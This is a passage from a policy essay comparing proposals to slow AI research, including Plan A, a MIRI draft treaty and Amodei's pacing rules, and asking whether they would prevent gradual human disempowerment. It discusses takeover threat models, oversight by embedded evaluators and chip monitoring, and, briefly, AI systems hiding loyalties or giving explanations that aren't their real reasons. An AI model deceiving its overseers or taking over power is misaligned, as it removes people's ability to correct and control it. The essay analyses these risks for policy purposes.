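
The bargain itself could also fail. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Better inspections can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how much power each country should have.

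The same critique raises a privacy problem. Inspectors could read nearly everything that passed through the monitored chips, at a time when most people used AI for most things. Only about one in a million chips would come with a firm promise not to keep users' data. The project answered that the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private use, and that the alternatives to it might be worse for privacy. Governments might not keep such a promise, since nothing in the deal punishes them for breaking it.

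The project also offers alternatives. Under Plan B, which assumes that China won't make a deal, America goes as slowly as it can without losing its lead and tries to slow China down. Under Plan S, governments stop building more capable AI altogether, perhaps for decades. The project considers this a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. Some readers prefer a version of Plan A that lets research continue but restricts the supply of chips, and one thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years.

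### A treaty to stop

The most detailed version of Plan S is the draft treaty mentioned earlier, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for over twenty years. The treaty would create a coalition led by America and China. People could keep using today's AI, but nobody could build much better systems until there was a safe way to do it.

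The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and make developers report those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to register it and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. By the formula above, 16 H100s would need about five years to do 10²⁴ operations, so a group small enough to avoid registration couldn't easily exceed the main limit. It could pass the reporting level in under three weeks, but a run of that size is one ten-thousandth of the threshold in California's law.

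Better algorithms would weaken these limits as well. If training became three times as efficient each year, after four years those 16 chips could match a 10²⁴ run in about three weeks. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient or make compliance harder to verify. This ban is the treaty's most demanding part, because inspectors can't monitor a mathematician working at home as easily as they can count chips. The treaty would also rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect such work. If a country persisted with banned work, the others could respond with anything from sanctions to destroying its AI hardware.

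A reader of Plan A proposed going further by giving advanced AI knowledge only to researchers with security clearances and punishing them if they shared it. Another reader asked what would happen if those researchers found a way to build superintelligence with very few chips. Secrecy might keep the method from terrorists, but both governments would know it, and either could use it without the other finding out.

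Plan A and the treaty both depend on finding nearly all the chips, and differ mainly over what to do next. Under Plan A, the world builds AI as capable as brilliant humans and uses it to solve alignment, so inspectors have to supervise very capable systems inside whitesites. Under the treaty, nobody builds such systems, so less can go wrong if inspectors make a mistake. But the treaty would probably have to last longer, and if it collapsed, companies could resume where they had stopped. A supporter of the treaty could answer that the coalition should destroy many of the chips and factories at the start, so that a restart would take years.

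### Amodei's steps and principles

Amodei proposes a slowdown that could begin without China. His September plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments needn't take in strict order. First, frontier companies admit embedded evaluators, who check training methods as well as finished models and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked, with government help where laws hinder such agreements. Finally, democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify them.

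In November he added five principles for American law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of them in detail:

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the dangers whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test each model, and the government can block its training, internal use or release.
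- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After training a significantly better model, a company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Pacing.** Companies can't train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

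The speed limit is the most original of these. If a new model makes research g times as fast as the old one did, a wait of w days costs the company

w × (1 − 1/g)

days of progress, because researchers carry on with the old model in the meantime. If g is 1.5, a 75-day wait costs 25 days per model, or about five months over six models. Lifland's more detailed simulation gives a similar answer. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. It would delay full automation of AI research by only about two.

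An embedded evaluator could check when researchers started using a model, so the rule is fairly easy to inspect. Its weak point is deciding what counts as a new model. A company that improved its model slightly every week might claim that none of the changes was significant. Researchers might also use the new model for safety work, which the rule allows, and learn things from it that help improve the next model.

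Lifland supports much of this but thinks it is too little. He expects alignment to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible to show China that America is serious about a deal. He would also rather cap the share of chips that companies use for research than let regulators judge whether each model is safe enough. Inspectors can measure that share directly, whereas judging safety requires a science that doesn't yet exist. However, the cap would slow careful and careless companies equally.

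| | Plan A | Amodei's plan | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | America and China, then others | American companies and lawmakers first | A coalition led by America and China |
| What it limits | Chips, capability, research methods | Use of new models for research; unsafe training and release | Chips, training runs, research |
| Progress meanwhile | Continues under a rising ceiling, then pauses | Continues more slowly | Mostly stops |
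| Who checks | Each country's auditors, with monitoring equipment | Evaluators inside companies, government testers | International inspectors, intelligence agencies |
| Main weakness | No procedure for settling disputes | Little effect on China | Research is hard to police |

### What people have promised

Public support for slowing AI research grew quickly in 2026, but much of it is not binding. The July letter from AI company employees asked the American government to help prepare tools, and in September Altman, Musk and Hassabis all voiced support for slowing down. Neither the letter nor their statements oblige their companies to delay training a model.

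Governments have also taken small steps. As Amodei describes it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates measures like embedded evaluators across the industry but doesn't require them. The planned incident hotline with China could stop either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it would give officials practice in working together. But it wouldn't limit what either country builds, and either could still hide an incident from the other.

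### What companies have done

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and plans to give several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could hardly have raised that objection without its access to Anthropic.

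Anthropic's redactions show that the evaluators were not fully independent, although METR could at least disclose the redactions and say whether they affected its conclusions. An inspector in Plan A would need much stronger rights, because a Chinese official wouldn't accept an American company's summary of evidence that nobody else could see.

Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's simulation suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly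 too low. Both views could be right, because Anthropic could lose customers and prestige over six weeks while AI research, which continued during the delay, barely slowed.

The company will also try a short version of its proposed speed limit, waiting 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for capabilities research. Lifland thinks that keeping this up would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and of white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. That is a fair description of the delay, but the trial is more useful as practice for a longer wait, because evaluators can find out whether anyone gets round it.

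METR's November assessment estimated that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At double speed, a company makes 24 months' worth of progress in a year. If it stopped all research for six weeks of that year, it would still make about 21 months' worth. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year.

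This doesn't show that Anthropic broke its word. Most of the period METR measured came before Amodei called for slowing in September, and the 14-day wait came later still. Scores for Anthropic's internal models kept rising, from 175.8 in August to 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, but three models are too few to tell whether the pace changed.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point to its decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The statement gathered over 1,000 signatures within a week, but that doesn't settle whether Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors. The February decision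 is stronger evidence, because it shows that Anthropic can withdraw a voluntary commitment when it becomes hard to keep.

### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have binding laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These laws can help outsiders notice a problem, but they don't limit how fast a company may improve its models.

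A bill introduced in California in early December would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research, starting in April 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). It would also make them wait before using a new model in that research. The wait would start again whenever the company changed the model, which leaves less room to argue about what counts as new. The bill covers only developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, so it largely avoids Sacks's objection about small companies. Lifland and colleagues aren't neutral, since they have advised one of the bill's sponsors.

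Mowshowitz (2026) also supports the bill, but says in *RTFB* that he would not have endorsed one like it a year ago because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. Legislators introduced a bill for a complete moratorium at about the same time, and neither has become law. If the research cap became law, inspectors would have to decide which work counted as research. A company could run the same AI agent on the same chips for a customer in the morning and for its own engineers in the afternoon, and only its internal records would show the difference.

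## Would slowing AI prevent a peaceful takeover?

Slowing AI research would probably delay a peaceful takeover, but it wouldn't prevent one unless people used the time to protect their influence or stopped development before AI could replace most workers. Most arguments for slowing research are about other dangers. Amodei and Pachocki want time to align and monitor their models, which would make a sudden takeover less likely. But an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants can still replace the owner's staff, and a government can still come to depend on it. How fast companies and governments adopt AI may matter more for a peaceful takeover than how fast researchers improve it.

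Slowing research could even speed up adoption. Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research. For a company that now splits its computing power equally, that would mean 60% less for research and 60% more for customers. Better models would arrive later, but existing ones would probably get cheaper and spread faster. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says it would be much better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last. That order makes sense to someone who fears runaway self-improvement, but other people could lose their jobs sooner.

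### Work and income under Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between America and China, is a useful test because it describes a slowdown that works. Yet in its scenario, the American economy nearly doubles every year from about 2033, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37. That growth is much faster than in even the "extreme" scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, where GDP is only 32% higher by 2030.

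Jobs disappear because the deal pauses AI at the level of the best human experts, and such systems can already do most work faster and more cheaply than people. The deal also limits robots, but only loosely. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes an American cap of 80 million robots in 2032, with production allowed to grow fourfold each year. If each robot works three times as many hours as a person, that many robots could do the work of 240 million people, which is more than the American workforce.

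People live on a citizens' dividend that, according to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Paying $1.6 million to every American would cost over $500 trillion a year, more than 15 times today's American economy, so that figure depends heavily on how one adjusts for falling prices. According to a footnote quoted by one reader of *AI 2040*, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, as fast as the world economy. People therefore keep their share of income, unlike those in the earlier example whose share fell from 60% to 10%, but they keep it because governments choose to pay them, when hardly anyone needs their work.

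### Would people stay in control?

Unlike an ordinary pension, the dividend rises with the production of computing power, so people could keep bidding for land as the AI economy grew. But a government could cut it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could still vote, work and move away, whereas in Plan A 92% of Americans couldn't strike and the government wouldn't need their taxes. Kokotajlo recognises the danger that citizens without jobs become "just mouths to feed".

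Plan A would also require AI companies to publish how they train their models, which Kokotajlo compares to the ingredient label on food. This would help outsiders find hidden loyalties or a political bias that could swing an election. Publication would do less against gradual disempowerment, because the data centres that serve customers would stay private. For example, outsiders could not tell from the published research that a ministry had lost its last human experts.

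Voters would have AI advisers to help them judge policies, which could protect them. But reliable lie detectors for AI wouldn't be available until 2037, when most people would already have lost their jobs. For several years, voters would have to trust advisers whose honesty they couldn't fully test.

Spreading AI across many companies and countries makes it harder for one of them to seize power, but the resulting competition pushes companies to replace people. Plan A's limits on growth partly address this. Alexander points out that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America would be nine times larger relative to China after ten years. If both countries accept the same limit, neither has to automate its government just to keep up. But companies within each country would still compete.

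As a last protection, Plan A lets each side destroy computing power built since the deal began if the deal collapses. They could use remote kill switches or attack data centres placed in third countries. America might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. This could prevent a sudden race to superintelligence. But by 2036 the data centres would be running farms, hospitals and factories. Destroying them would be costly in 2031 and perhaps unbearable five years later, unless countries had kept enough people and older machines to run essential services, which Plan A does not ensure.

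Around 2040, once people are very confident that AI systems are aligned, they hand over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Elected leaders still decide policy, but AI systems have the final say over nuclear weapons and can stop a coup, which protects people against a would-be dictator. However, the AI systems would have to decide what counts as a coup, and people would depend on the systems' goodwill to have their policies carried out. One of the plan's authors wrote in the discussion of *AI 2040* that people should "mostly be handing off to the AIs at this point".

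So if Plan A succeeds, it ends in something close to a peaceful takeover, though a deliberate one. Those who would accept a lawful transfer of power may see no problem with this, especially after a decade of alignment research. Others care whether people could still refuse in 2040, after years without jobs. Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped critique the plan, wants a slower handover, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the people who wrote the plan would prefer one too. Alexander would delay the final step to superintelligence until 2100 if necessary, but that delay would begin after the handover of weapons.

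### What extra time could change

Plan A predicts that without a slowdown, superintelligence would arrive ten years sooner, leaving much less time to arrange a dividend or anything else. It therefore doesn't show that slowing is useless.

Slowing AI helps most when it lets institutions respond before they become dependent on it. If AI makes 10% of a government's important decisions and that share doubles every year, a law that takes three years to pass will take effect when the share is 80%. If the share doubles every three years, it will be only 20% by then, and the government will still employ most of the people it would need to change course. Early warnings also become more useful, because officials have time to run a trial, find that it fails and try something else. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't simply deal with such problems as they emerge, and at the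 slower speed they often could.

These benefits require slower adoption, which slower research doesn't guarantee. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) says that if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy, retraining and job-search help may not restore full employment, and policymakers would then have to consider the pace of AI rollout. They might slow it by licensing AI for particular jobs, or by making employers give long notice before replacing staff. Such rules could protect people even if research continued at full speed, but companies would have more to gain from breaking them as AI improved.

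### Why time alone may not be enough

Existing models could keep replacing people for years after research stopped. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved again, it would change society about as much as the internet did, over roughly 20 years. That would be a large change but probably not a takeover. Today's models still make too many mistakes to run an office alone, and robots can't do most physical work. A lasting halt at today's level would probably prevent a peaceful takeover, but a ten-year slowdown that ended with AI as good as the best experts would not.

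A model by the economist Pascual Restrepo helps to explain why the outcome of AI development matters more than its pace. In the model, as computing power grows, AI takes over all the "bottleneck" work that would otherwise hold back growth. People may keep some other jobs, but their wages move towards the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Growth no longer depends on the jobs people keep, so a strike would do little damage. Slower growth in computing power would delay this outcome without changing it, and better alignment wouldn't change it either. The model doesn't cover political power, which people could keep if they owned the computers and could defend their claim to them.

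Slow change may also provoke less resistance. Farming fell from about 40% of American jobs in 1900 to under 2% in 2000, and governments subsidised farmers but never seriously tried to stop tractors. This worked out well because people found other jobs and kept their influence. If people lost influence to AI just as slowly, each generation might compare its position only with that of its parents and see little to protest. This risk is a good reason to measure influence during a slowdown. It is a weak argument for fast change, because people who noticed a fast change might have no time to stop it.

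### Taxing the use of AI

Some measures would protect people's influence directly, whether or not research slowed. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. At a 10% rate, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of AI use it sold. The cloud company that ran the model would check the number of tokens. If it couldn't, it would apply a standard rate for that kind of model, and inspectors would examine the system only as a last resort.

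Governments could collect the tax wherever people used AI, even if the model ran abroad. This is the tax's best feature, because a country with no AI companies could still pay for schools and pensions. But the country would have to act before it depended so heavily on foreign AI that the suppliers, or their governments, could make it back down. Companies that ran models on their own chips would also be hard to check, and some cloud companies would be checking their own models.

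The tax would do less to keep people in work. In the earlier example of ten competing companies, one company replaced a worker costing 100 with AI costing 30, and its rivals lost sales of 31.5. A tax of 31.5 per job would make the company bear that loss, while a 10% token tax would add only 3. The company might not pay even that, because the proposed tax covers only final consumption and exempts AI that businesses buy for their own production. The exemption protects investment, but the tax would also miss companies that trade mostly with one another. Irwin and colleagues design it for an economy where people are still the main consumers. It could fund people during the early stages of disempowerment, but it would raise relatively little once people no longer did most of the spending.

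### Owning the machines

If people owned AI companies, they could receive the profits without relying on wages. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national fund, partly paid for by AI companies, that would give every American a stake in the growth from AI. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) reports that the plan would also shift taxes from payrolls to capital gains. *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* (Saunders) reports that by June, Trump, Bernie Sanders, Altman and Elon Musk had all backed sharing AI wealth in some form, though they disagreed about who should control it.

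That disagreement is central, because money and power can go to different people. If a public fund owned 20% of every AI company and a minister voted all its shares, citizens would get the income but the minister would have the influence. If citizens voted the shares themselves, influence would spread more widely, but those who needed cash might sell theirs until a few investors owned nearly all of them. A law could let people keep the income and votes but forbid them to sell. It would still fail to keep influence with citizens if they simply voted as their AI advisers recommended.

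Timing also matters for spreading share ownership. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* describes how the 401(k), an American retirement account that workers fund from their wages, gave ordinary people access to shares. Similar accounts could help only while people had wages to save, so after widespread job losses governments would have to give people assets outright. Foreigners would be in an even weaker position. Yelizarova argues for a global dividend in *The Missing Institution*, but people in poor countries can't vote out an American government that stops paying it.

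### Decisions only people may make

Kulveit and colleagues recommend limiting AI influence and strengthening the ways people use their own. One option is to reserve some decisions for people, such as criminal sentences, declarations of war and changes to the constitution. Parliaments and courts would have to reserve these decisions while they still employed people who could make them well. Having a person merely sign off on an AI's decision would achieve little. A court might also need enough clerks to research a case without AI, and regular practice in doing so.

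It is easiest to reserve decisions for humans where speed matters little. A country loses hardly anything if its judges take an extra month over a constitutional case, but it could lose a war if its officers take an extra minute to approve each missile interception. Armies would therefore face the most pressure to abandon the rule, even though soldiers' ability to refuse orders is one of the strongest protections people have. An agreement between rival armies might help if each could check the other's compliance.

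Kulveit and colleagues' other remedies face similar problems:

| Remedy | How it would help | Who would have to act early | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what AI systems can own | They couldn't build up wealth of their own | Legislatures, before AI systems have property to defend | People own everything on paper but follow AI advice |
| Give people AI delegates | Each person has a fast, capable negotiator | Developers and governments, before officials restrict public versions | The delegates do all the politics and people stop taking part |
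| Require decisions that people can understand | Officials and voters can challenge them | Courts and ministries, while they employ experts | AI gives a simple explanation that isn't the real reason |
| Make democracy faster and more representative | Voters can respond sooner | Parliaments, while election results still bind governments | People vote more often on questions they can't judge |

Limiting AI property also conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property so that they have something to lose. A government worried mainly about violence might grant AI systems property rights that a government worried mainly about gradual disempowerment would refuse. Readers of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* disagreed about AI delegates too. They couldn't settle whether the main difficulty was getting a loyal AI to everyone or whether people would lose influence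 even if everyone had one. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Measuring influence and acting on it

Measurement helps only if people act on it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that supporters and opponents of slowing agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, after which both would be much more open to a slowdown. People who expect no disaster would give up little by agreeing. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make and enforce the agreement, since people have crossed earlier red lines with almost no hesitation.

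The unemployment rate would also be a poor trigger for slowing AI adoption to prevent a peaceful takeover. It normally counts only people who are looking for work. In Plan A, most adults live comfortably on a dividend and might stop looking, so unemployment could be low when only 8% of Americans had jobs. Better triggers would be the share of adults in work and tests of whether hospitals and ministries could run without AI. Legislators could write these triggers into law, so that crossing one automatically slowed further AI adoption in government until the services passed the tests again. A later parliament could repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly, while voters could still object.
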